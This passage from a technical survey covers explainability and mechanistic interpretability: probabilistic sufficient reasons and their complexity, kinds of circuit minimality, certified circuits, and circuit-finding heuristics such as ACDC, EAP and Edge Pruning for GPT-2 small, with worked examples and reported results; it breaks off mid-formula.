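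The difficulty is finding a combination of features to free together. Arenas and colleagues first reduce Clique to a problem about logical formulas in which some variables have fixed values and the rest are random. The problem is to decide whether some of the fixed variables can be freed without lowering the expected number of true clauses. Freeing a variable makes some clauses more likely to be true and others less likely, so the best choice depends on which other variables are free. The researchers then build a tree whose probability of outputting 1 equals the expected share of true clauses.

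They leave open whether the problem stays hard for a fixed δ, such as 0.9, but they show that finding the smallest reason is hard for every fixed δ. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that approximation is also hard. It is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small reason with a very high probability from trees where even a reason with a mediocre probability needs almost all the features.

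Two restrictions make the problem easier. The first is that the model is monotone, meaning that switching an input from 0 to 1 never turns a prediction of 1 into a 0. For a prediction of 1, deleting features one at a time then finds a subset-minimal reason, provided the probabilities are easy to compute. This works because fixing a feature at 0 never raises the probability of that prediction and fixing one at 1 never lowers it, so if several features can be deleted together, at least one of them can be deleted first. The second restriction is that the model is a tree in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can work upwards from the leaves, recording the best probability for each number of fixed features and each choice of shared ones. This finds even the smallest reason in polynomial time.

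In practice, one can also stop when no single feature can be removed from the set, even though it might still be possible to remove several together. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva tested this in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) on binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits. Exact reasons averaged 19 to 30 pixels, depending on the pair. With δ = 0.99, the averages fell to between 9 and 13, but the search took 59 to 677 times as long.

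For simpler models, the reduction in size can be smaller. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports results on tumour data for a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. The classifier's exact reasons already averaged 5.3 features. In one setting, the probabilistic reasons averaged 3.0 features and held with an average probability of 95%.

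### Small reasons for most inputs

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must come close to the smallest reason for every input. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) relaxes both requirements. Its algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs, and the paper compares the size of the algorithm's reasons with the model's average certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest exact sufficient reason averaged over all inputs. In the loan model, four of the eight possible applicants have no income, which is enough for a rejection, and the decision for each of the other four takes two features to explain, so the average is 1.5.

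For most uniformly random binary inputs, the algorithm returns a δ-sufficient reason whose size is at most polynomial in this average and in the inverses of two error rates. These rates are the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail and 1 − δ. The size bound doesn't depend on the total number of features. The algorithm only needs to run the model, so it also works for neural networks with binary inputs, and the number of runs is polynomial.

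The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, and the features on that path form the reason. At each step it computes only which feature the tree would test next, so it never builds the whole tree, which can have over a billion leaves at depth 30. A theorem by Clifford Smyth guarantees that a shallow tree exists whenever the average certificate complexity is small.

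The algorithm next picks the feature whose value, once known, most reduces noise sensitivity. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the prediction changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn. Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section, instead adds the feature that most raises the estimated probability of the prediction.

The difference matters for a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1 (XOR) and ignores its other features. Fixing any single feature leaves the probability at 1/2, so Anchors cannot distinguish x1 and x2 from the irrelevant features and may add every irrelevant feature first. Noise sensitivity does distinguish them. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the prediction changes with probability 0.095. Fixing x1 lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged.

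The algorithm finishes by sampling to check its reason, and returns nothing if the reason fails the check. The bound on the reason's size is extremely loose. If both error rates are 10%, the bound that follows from the proof exceeds 10^50 features, even before constant factors. The bound shows that the size need not grow with the number of features, but it doesn't predict how large a reason will be for a real model.

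### Single neurons

For a single neuron with coin-toss inputs, it is easy to find the best set of features to fix, and the only hard part is computing the exact probability that the prediction holds. Suppose two features support the prediction, one by 5 points and the other by 2, and a feature left free is equally likely to add or subtract its points. Fixing the first gives a total of 7 or 3, while fixing the second gives 7 or −3. Fixing the stronger feature is therefore never worse. The best set of each size consists of the features that support the prediction most, just as for exact reasons.

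This leaves one candidate per size, and the probability never falls as we add supporting features. Binary search therefore needs only a few probability estimates, which we can get by sampling if we allow a small tolerance in δ. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al.) cites work by Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) that uses sampling this way for linear models.

### Averaging over all inputs

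*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that averaging over inputs restores much of the structure that the probabilistic test lacks. The global value of a feature set S is the probability that the prediction stays the same when we draw a random input, fix its features in S and redraw the rest. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if this value is at least δ.

For "x1 or x2" with coin-toss features, fixing x1 has these effects:

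| Input | Nothing fixed | x1 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 3/4 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average | 5/8 | 3/4 |

The probability falls for (0,1) but rises for the other three inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average probability never falls, whatever the distribution. For a binary feature that is 1 with probability p, it rises by the mean of 2p(1 − p)(g1 − g0)², which cannot be negative. Here g1 and g0 are the probabilities of a positive prediction with the feature at 1 and at 0. In the example, the average rises by 2 × 1/4 × (1 − 1/2)² = 1/8.

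Because the global value is monotone, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal global reason. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, since one can compute the value by going through pairs of leaves. There is only one subset-minimal exact global reason, but there can be very many probabilistic ones. In a majority vote among 21 binary features, some choice of δ gives 352,716 subset-minimal reasons.

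If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the example, fixing x1 adds 1/8 if nothing else is fixed and 1/4 if x2 is already fixed. The corresponding value for contrastive reasons is the average probability that redrawing the features in S changes the prediction. This value is submodular, meaning that a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Freeing x1 adds 1/4 if nothing else is free but only 1/8 if x2 is already free. Neither property holds at a single input. For the loan applicant, fixing the collateral adds 1/8 if nothing else is fixed, nothing if the guarantor is fixed, and 1/4 if the income is fixed.

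Submodularity matters because greedy addition, which repeatedly adds the feature with the largest gain, gives good approximate solutions for submodular functions. Bassan and colleagues use a classic result by Laurence Wolsey to show that, on a dataset, greedy addition finds a global contrastive reason whose size is within a factor of the minimum, and that this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. They also assume independent features, which is hard to reconcile with using a dataset, because features in a dataset are exactly independent only if every combination of their values appears. For 30 binary features, this requires over a billion rows, and the logarithmic factor then gives a guarantee no better than returning all 30 features.

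Their guarantee for sufficient reasons is weaker still. It has an extra term that depends on how much a feature's contribution grows as the set grows. Their argument that this term stays finite assumes that a feature with no effect by itself never matters, which is false for XOR. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, or if ten other features are all 1. Fixing x1 and x2 almost always determines the prediction. But neither adds anything alone, while each of the other ten adds a tiny amount, so greedy addition fixes those ten first. For δ = 0.9 it returns 12 features, although two are enough.

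An explanation that is good on average can also be bad for individual predictions. In the loan model, income alone has a global value of 81%. The model rejects an applicant who has an income but neither collateral nor a guarantor, yet fixing her income preserves that rejection only 25% of the time.

### The choice of distribution

All these probabilities depend on how we draw the free features, even when the model stays the same. If applicants have collateral and a guarantor independently, each with probability 50%, income secures the loan with probability 75%. If each has probability only 10%, still independently, income secures the loan with probability 19%. If 95% of applicants with an income have at least one of the two, the probability is 95%.

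Most of the guarantees above assume independent features, and Blanc and colleagues' algorithm assumes uniform binary ones. Real features are correlated, so fixing some of them changes the likely values of the others. We then have to sample the free features from inputs that match the fixed ones, which can take a lot of computation. If one input in 1,000 matches, collecting 1,060 samples by discarding the rest takes over a million draws. A generative model could produce matching inputs directly, but the explanation would then also depend on that model's accuracy.

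Correlations can make a feature seem to matter when the model doesn't use it. Bassan and colleagues use the model f = x1 with a second feature x2 that is correlated with x1. Both are 0 with probability 0.4, both are 1 with probability 0.3, only x1 is 1 with probability 0.1, and only x2 is 1 with probability 0.2. Fixing x2 alone raises the global value from 0.52 to 0.60, but fixing it adds nothing if x1 is already fixed, so the global value is not supermodular.

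At the input (1,1), the prediction holds with probability 0.4 if nothing is fixed and 0.6 if x2 is fixed. {2} is therefore a 0.6-sufficient reason for the prediction, even though x2 has no influence on it. If we instead draw x1 independently of x2, the probability stays at 0.4. This corresponds to intervening on x2 in a causal model, and it attributes none of the prediction to x2. The drawback is that the model may have to classify combinations of features that never occur together.

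## Weaker kinds of minimality and certified circuits

A circuit explains a network's response by the parts of the network that produced it, rather than by features of the input. It can consist of neurons or larger components, such as convolutional filters. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour on the inputs of interest. To test this, engineers run the network with every component outside the circuit patched, often to zero.

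The smallest faithful circuit is hard to find even for a single input, where each test takes one run. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard even with the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit as parameters. They also rule out polynomial-time approximation schemes under standard assumptions, but leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit for one input. They therefore propose a weaker goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is easy to find. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) add another kind of minimality between subset-minimality and quasi-minimality, and use a verifier to certify that the circuits are faithful.

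### Four kinds of minimality

A component is a breaking point of a faithful circuit if removing it makes the circuit unfaithful. A faithful circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if at least one of its components is a breaking point
- locally minimal if every component is a breaking point
- subset-minimal if no proper subset is faithful
- cardinally minimal, or minimum, if no faithful circuit has fewer components

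Hadad and colleagues illustrate these with a network that has two binary inputs and six components. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if, with the removed components set to 0, it also outputs x2 on all four inputs. A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains an odd number of v1, v4 and v5 (so that x2 remains) and an even number of v2, v3, v4 and v5 (so that x1 cancels). Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful.

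| Kind | Number of circuits | Size of the largest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | 6 | all six components |
| Locally minimal | 8 | 5 | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | 2 | {v2, v4} |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | {v1} |

Removing v6 never changes the output, so no circuit that contains it is locally minimal. Removing any other component from a faithful circuit makes one of the two counts wrong. All 16 faithful circuits are therefore quasi-minimal, and the eight without v6 are locally minimal. In {v1, v2, v3}, for example, removing v1 changes the output to 0, and removing only v2 or only v3 changes it to x1 XOR x2. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which is faithful by itself, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because it outputs x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2 and neither component outputs x2 alone.

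The circuit {v1, …, v5} is locally minimal, although Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal. Removing v2, for instance, leaves nothing to cancel v3. The circuit {v1, v6} is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

No component can be removed from a subset-minimal circuit, but a user who accepts one instead of a minimum circuit may miss a simpler mechanism. Someone who finds {v2, v4} might conclude that the network recovers x2 by combining two signals, although v1 copies x2.

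A locally minimal circuit can consist almost entirely of components that cancel one another. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, one hidden neuron passes an input x between 0 and 1 to the output. The other hidden neurons come in pairs, with one adding x to the output and the other subtracting it. Removing any single neuron changes the output, but removing a whole pair does not. With 50 pairs, all 101 hidden neurons form a locally minimal circuit, although one neuron is enough to produce the same output.

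Quasi-minimality guarantees even less, since the full XOR network satisfies it. The user learns only that the circuit needs one known component, which the full network may not need. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, and the circuit includes just one of them. That neuron is a breaking point of the circuit, but removing it from the full network doesn't change the behaviour, because the other neuron still produces it.

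### Finding a breaking point by binary search

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only about log2(n) faithfulness checks for n components. The algorithm by Adolfi and colleagues puts the components in some order and tracks two numbers, low and high. Removing the first low components leaves a faithful circuit, and removing the first high components does not. Low starts at 0 and high at n, assuming the empty circuit is unfaithful. Each step tests the point halfway between them, then moves low there if the circuit is still faithful and high there if it is not. When high is one more than low, the component at position high is a breaking point.

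Take the XOR network in the order v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1:

1. Removing the first three components leaves {v1, v2, v3}, which outputs x2. This is faithful, so low becomes 3.
2. Halfway between 3 and 6, rounded down, is 4. Removing v3 as well leaves {v1, v2}, which outputs x1 XOR x2. This is unfaithful, so high becomes 4.

The algorithm returns {v1, v2, v3} with v3 as its breaking point. In the opposite order, both checks fail and it returns all six components, with v1 as the breaking point.

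The search always succeeds because the sequence of ever smaller circuits starts with a faithful one and ends with an unfaithful one. Removing one more component must therefore make a faithful circuit unfaithful at some point between low and high. There may be several such points, and the search finds only one. In the example, the sequence also contains the minimum circuit {v1}, which the search misses.

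For a million components, 20 checks are enough, and on a single input each check is one run of the network. If the circuit must be faithful on every possible input, each check can itself be hard, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open the complexity of that version.

They also use quasi-minimality to interpret the results of a popular method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain why its circuits are often useful but contain many components that don't matter. Binary search could reduce its n runs to log2(n), though the resulting circuit would usually be larger.

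### Deleting one component at a time

Greedy deletion finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons for features, but it gives a weaker result for circuits. Suppose an output neuron fires if a + b − c ≥ 1, and the hidden neurons a, b and c all equal 1 on the given input. The sum is 1, so the neuron fires. Removing a or b lowers the sum to 0, so a pass in the order a, b, c keeps both. It then removes c, which raises the sum to 2, and returns {a, b}, even though either a or b alone would now be enough to make the neuron fire.

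Neither a nor b is a breaking point any more, because each is now enough by itself, so the result is not even quasi-minimal. Hadad and colleagues therefore claim only that a single pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit along the way, which happens the first time the pass has to keep a component.

A second pass removes a and leaves {b}. Repeating passes until one removes nothing always produces a locally minimal circuit, because the last pass tested every remaining component. In the worst case each pass removes one component, so the total is n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 checks. For 1,000 components, that is 500,500 checks, compared with 1,000 for a single pass and 10 for binary search.

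### What monotonicity would guarantee

The difficulty comes from neurons like c that cancel others. The circuit {a} is faithful but {a, c} is not, so adding neurons to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. A faithfulness test is monotone if this never happens.

With a monotone test, one greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. To prove this, suppose the pass returns C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C is also faithful. Choose a component i that is in C but not in C′. When the pass tested removing i, the current circuit D contained all of C, and the pass kept i because D without i was unfaithful. But D without i contains C′, so by monotonicity it must be faithful, which is a contradiction.

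Monotone tests also allow faster methods. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains a divide-and-conquer method that Ulrich Junker introduced in 2004 and proves it correct. The method splits the components in half and tests whether the first half is enough. If so, it discards the second half after one check. Otherwise it finds which components of the second half are needed alongside the first half, and then which of the first half are needed alongside those. If only one of 1,024 components matters, the method finds it in at most 20 checks. The result is subset-minimal, which binary search for a breaking point does not guarantee.

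### Making the faithfulness test monotone

Zero-patching is not monotone, as the example with a, b and c shows. Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test with two requirements. Input robustness means the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Patching robustness means the output stays within δ when the components outside the circuit take the values they have on any input in a second region.

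The combined test runs the circuit on an input z from the input region Z. It sets the components outside the circuit to the values they have when the full network processes an input z′ from the patching region Z′. The circuit passes if its output is within δ of the full network's output on z for every z in Z and z′ in Z′.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this test is monotone if Z′ contains Z and the activations that inputs in Z′ produce are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input in Z′ gives some components certain values, and another input in Z′ gives other components certain values, then a single input in Z′ produces all these values together.

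When a component joins the circuit, it responds to z instead of copying its value from z′. Because Z′ contains Z, the patches for the smaller circuit already included the component's value on z. Closure ensures that they also included this value combined with the other components' values on z′. The larger circuit can therefore produce only outputs that the test of the smaller one already covered.

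Without closure, the test can fail to be monotone even if Z′ contains Z. For example, a network could have inputs x and y, hidden neurons h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = y, and output h1 − h2 + h3. The circuit {h3} passes because h1 and h2 both use the value of x from the same alternative input, so they cancel. Adding h1 makes the circuit fail, because h1 now uses the original x while h2 still uses the alternative one. Adding h2 as well makes it pass again.

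Read literally, closure fails for practically any network whose components lie in more than one layer, because the neurons in one layer determine those in the next. If a later neuron varies at all over Z′, we can combine its value on one input with the earlier layer's values on another input where it takes a different value, and no single run can produce that combination.

A still stricter test avoids the problem. It gives each component a range, such as one computed with interval bounds, that contains every value the component can take when the components feeding it vary over their own ranges. The components outside the circuit then vary independently over these ranges. A component added to the circuit stays within its range, so a larger circuit produces only outputs that the test has already covered. This makes the test monotone, but the test also includes combinations of activations that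 never occur together, so a circuit may need more components to pass.

### Blocking sets and lower bounds

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be much larger than necessary. To find out how much larger, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components that include at least one component from every faithful circuit. If the test is monotone, these are exactly the sets whose removal makes the full network unfaithful.

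Blocking sets relate to faithful circuits as contrastive reasons relate to sufficient reasons. A smallest set that intersects every blocking set is a minimum circuit, and a smallest set that intersects every faithful circuit is a minimum blocking set. *The Sets of Power* (2024) describes the general case for any monotone test and calls subset-minimal blocking sets "minimal breaks".

A partial list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Suppose five neurons are each a blocking set on their own, and three non-overlapping pairs of other neurons are also blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must then contain the five neurons and at least one from each pair, so it has at least eight components. A faithful circuit with eight components is therefore a minimum circuit, and one with ten is at most two components larger than the minimum.

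The algorithm tests the removal of each component alone, then every pair, then every triple, skipping sets that contain a blocking set it has already found. After each round, it computes a smallest hitting set and tests whether that set is faithful. If it is, the algorithm has found a minimum circuit. The tests within a round can run in parallel, but their number grows quickly. For example, 34 neurons form 561 pairs and 5,984 triples.

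If the test isn't monotone, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network makes it unfaithful, so the algorithm lists each of the five as a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is then {v1, …, v5}, which is faithful, so the algorithm returns it as a minimum circuit, although the true minimum is {v1}. A greedy pass in the order v1 to v6 returns the same five components, so the two methods can agree without either having found the minimum.

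### Circuits certified on four image datasets

Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion on four small image networks and checked faithfulness with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. A verifier normally examines one network, so they joined the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier must prove that the two outputs stay close throughout the region. Checking patching robustness requires an extra connection that copies activations from one network to the other, and the combined test requires three linked networks.

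The components were neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier for MNIST and convolutional filters in the other three networks. Those networks were ResNet-2B, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, a traffic sign classifier for GTSRB, and TaxiNet, which predicts a steering value from runway images. Each circuit had to explain three images at once, and for the classifiers all three came from the same class. A classifier's circuit was faithful if the score of the correct class stayed within a tolerance of 2 points (5 for GTSRB).

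Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits from the usual sampling approach, which checks only the three images themselves. Both methods patched the removed components to zero. Each pixel could change by up to 0.015 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for MNIST, 0.001 for GTSRB and 0.005 for TaxiNet.

| Dataset | Components | Sampled size | Sampled circuits robust | Sampled time | Certified size | Certified time |
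|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, because the algorithm removed a component only after the verifier proved that the smaller circuit was faithful. The percentages for sampled circuits leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. On CIFAR-10, certification added fewer than three filters on average, but took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second.

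On MNIST, the certified circuits were mostly the sampled circuits with some extra neurons. At a radius of 0.01, they had about four neurons that the sampled circuits lacked and were missing about one of the sampled circuits' neurons. Certifying a wider region adds more neurons and can leave almost the whole network in the circuit. At a radius of 0.05, certified MNIST circuits averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits were robust. TaxiNet circuits averaged 7.9 of 8 filters even at a radius of 0.01.

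The difference in size also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. When the predicted class only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, sampled MNIST circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and certified ones averaged 12. 73% of the sampled circuits were robust.

In a separate experiment on patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues found circuits by replacing the removed components' values with zeros or with averages over training images, then checked whether these circuits stayed faithful under patches from all nearby images. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the zero-patched circuits passed, as did 33% to 63% of the mean-patched ones. Timeouts excluded 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits, which had a much stricter tolerance of 0.1 points, contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each.

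On MNIST, the circuits certified for patching robustness had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for the zero-patched ones. Patches from nearby images barely change the removed components' values, so they disturb the output less than zeros do. If the patching region shrank to the image itself, every patch would equal the original value, and even the empty circuit would pass. A certified circuit may therefore be small because the patching region is small.

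To compare the kinds of minimality, Hadad and colleagues applied the combined test to 50 individual MNIST images, with a radius of 0.01 for inputs and 0.012 for patches. Binary search was the fastest method but returned larger circuits than greedy deletion. The blocking-set method was the slowest, even with 14 parallel workers and blocking sets limited to size three. It returned the empty circuit in one case, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from the results.

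No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from its blocking sets. Greedy deletion sometimes found a circuit that matched the bound exactly, and some of the hitting sets were certified as faithful. Both kinds of circuit would be minimum if the test were monotone. The patching region contained the input region, but Hadad and colleagues do not report checking closure under concatenation, which fails in a network with several layers like this one. Without monotonicity, the circuits are still provably faithful, but they may not be subset-minimal or minimum.

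### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A certified circuit can still depend heavily on which images the engineer chose to explain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this with a different guarantee, that the circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsamples of the dataset and combines the results for each component. It abstains on components whose results are too unclear to certify a decision.

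The resulting circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and reproduced the behaviour better, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. The method does not need a neural network verifier because it only runs the circuit-finding algorithm repeatedly. But its certificate covers only which components are chosen, not their effect, so a component can stay in the circuit under every permitted change to the dataset and still be redundant.

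## Circuit-finding heuristics for language models and how they are tested

Verifiers cannot yet handle language models, even GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights and is the model circuit researchers study most. An exact search for its smallest circuits is also not yet feasible. Researchers therefore use heuristics to find circuits and test the resulting circuits on sample prompts. The heuristics often find good circuits but do not guarantee that these circuits are faithful or minimal.

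The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each component takes as input the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it has an edge from every one of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and a circuit can be any subset of these.

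A circuit explains how a model does one task, and researchers define the task with pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), a clean prompt might be "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Tom" with a third name, so "Anna" is no longer a better continuation than "Tom". Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". To remove an edge, they run the model on the clean prompt but replace the edge's value with the one it has on the corrupted prompt.

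### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the method from the previous section that tries removals one by one. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each edge, it computes how much the removal increases the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

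This takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) per edge for each batch of prompts, and no backward passes. ACDC avoids the combinatorial search by assuming that an edge that hardly matters when tested will not matter after other edges are removed. In one experiment, the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the quality of the result.

ACDC can find very small circuits. In the Greater-Than task, the model gets a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1741, and has to complete it with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

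### Estimating effects with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give each edge the score

(corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of the performance measure at the clean value.

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the edge's value changes. A single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, computes it for every edge. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

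EAP assumes that the performance measure changes linearly as an edge moves from its clean to its corrupted value, and that the effects of different edges are additive. Syed and colleagues tested the linearity assumption on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP matched manually identified circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

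The straight-line assumption fails badly where the gradient is zero. Each neuron in a ReLU network has a flat region where a tiny change to its input has no effect but a large one can. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. They use five blends, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. Like EAP, it scores each edge separately and assumes that the effects add up.

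On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both, but computing those scores requires a separate run for every edge. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful, so measuring overlap is not a good replacement for testing behaviour.

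### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1. The edge carries its clean value when the mask is 1, its corrupted value when the mask is 0, and a blend of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to reduce the KL divergence from the full model while pushing most masks towards 0. Rounding the final masks to 0 or 1 gives the circuit.

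For GPT-2 small this takes 3,000 training steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the masked model on 32 prompts. Because the method trains the masks together, it can account for interactions that separate scores miss. It replaces the search over subsets with a continuous optimization problem, and assumes that gradient descent finds a good solution that remains good after the masks are rounded.

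Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI, using circuits that kept about 3.4% of the edges. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

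Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning beat guessing at this size. Edge Pruning's running time barely grew with the dataset because the number of training steps stayed the same. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

### Regression on recorded activations

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, does not patch anything. It records the activations of the chosen components in one forward pass per prompt, then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier ones. The regression minimises

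squared prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute weights.

The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges. The method uses no backward passes through the language model, but the regression can still require a lot of computation because the amount grows with the square of the number of components.

The method assumes that a linear model of the activations captures which components influence which others. Because it relies only on observation, it can mistake correlation for influence. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues call a spurious correlation. They present the result as a map of dependencies and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

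CircuitLasso was tested on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of transformers that researchers trained to contain known circuits. Its circuits had an average of 3.16 wrong or missing edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per task, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34.

### Why redundancy misleads single-component scores

Conmy and colleagues use an OR gate to show how these methods can fail. Suppose two heads have outputs x and y, and the model computes

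Y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

On the clean prompt, x = y = 1, so Y = 1. On the corrupted prompt, x = y = 0, so Y = 0. Patching in the corrupted value of x alone gives Y = 1 − max(0, 1 − 0 − 1) = 1. The output doesn't change, so the head scores zero, and the same holds for y. Patching both gives Y = 0, so the two heads together are responsible for the whole output.

| Score | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one head to 0 in the clean run | 0 | 0 |
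| Estimate the effect from the gradient at the clean values | 0 | 0 |
| Average the gradient over five blends | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Restore one head to 1 in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over blends works here because the gradient is 1 at the two blends closest to the corrupted prompt and 0 at the other three. Restoring heads in the corrupted run also works here, but it fails for an AND gate, where restoring one head has no effect even though patching either one destroys the output. A full model can contain both kinds of gate.

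ACDC removes whichever head it tries first, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the other. When Conmy and colleagues built this gate into a toy transformer, ACDC found only one of the heads. A gradient-based method for scoring heads found neither, and a learned mask found one of them along with some unnecessary parts. Regression can also fail to identify which head matters. If x and y are equal on every prompt, any way of dividing a positive weight between them gives the same error and penalty.

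Testing pairs of edges would solve this example, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. A behaviour with three interchangeable sources would require testing triples, and there are about 5.7 trillion of those.

Real models have this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task, and backup heads take over when researchers disable them. The main heads are like Suzy's rock and the backups like Billy's. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the logit difference fell when they patched each group. It fell by 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, so the measure wrongly ranked the backups above the main heads.

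Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct this with witnesses, the variables held fixed in the Halpern-Pearl definition. While patching a set of components, they hold some later components at their values from the clean prompt, so backups cannot respond. With witnesses, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. They average the effect over randomly chosen witnesses, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition requires searching for a single witness that reveals an effect. The average is much easier to estimate, but it can dilute an effect that only a few witnesses reveal.

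Their method, JuntaLearner, also patches whole sets of heads. It draws sets at random, with a trainable weight for each head, and uses gradients to favour heads that belong to sets with large effects. The sets start large, so that redundant heads can appear together, and shrink during training to separate important heads from the rest. The number of runs depends on the chosen training budget, not the number of heads, but the method is not guaranteed to draw the right combinations.

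### What faithfulness and completeness scores measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)),

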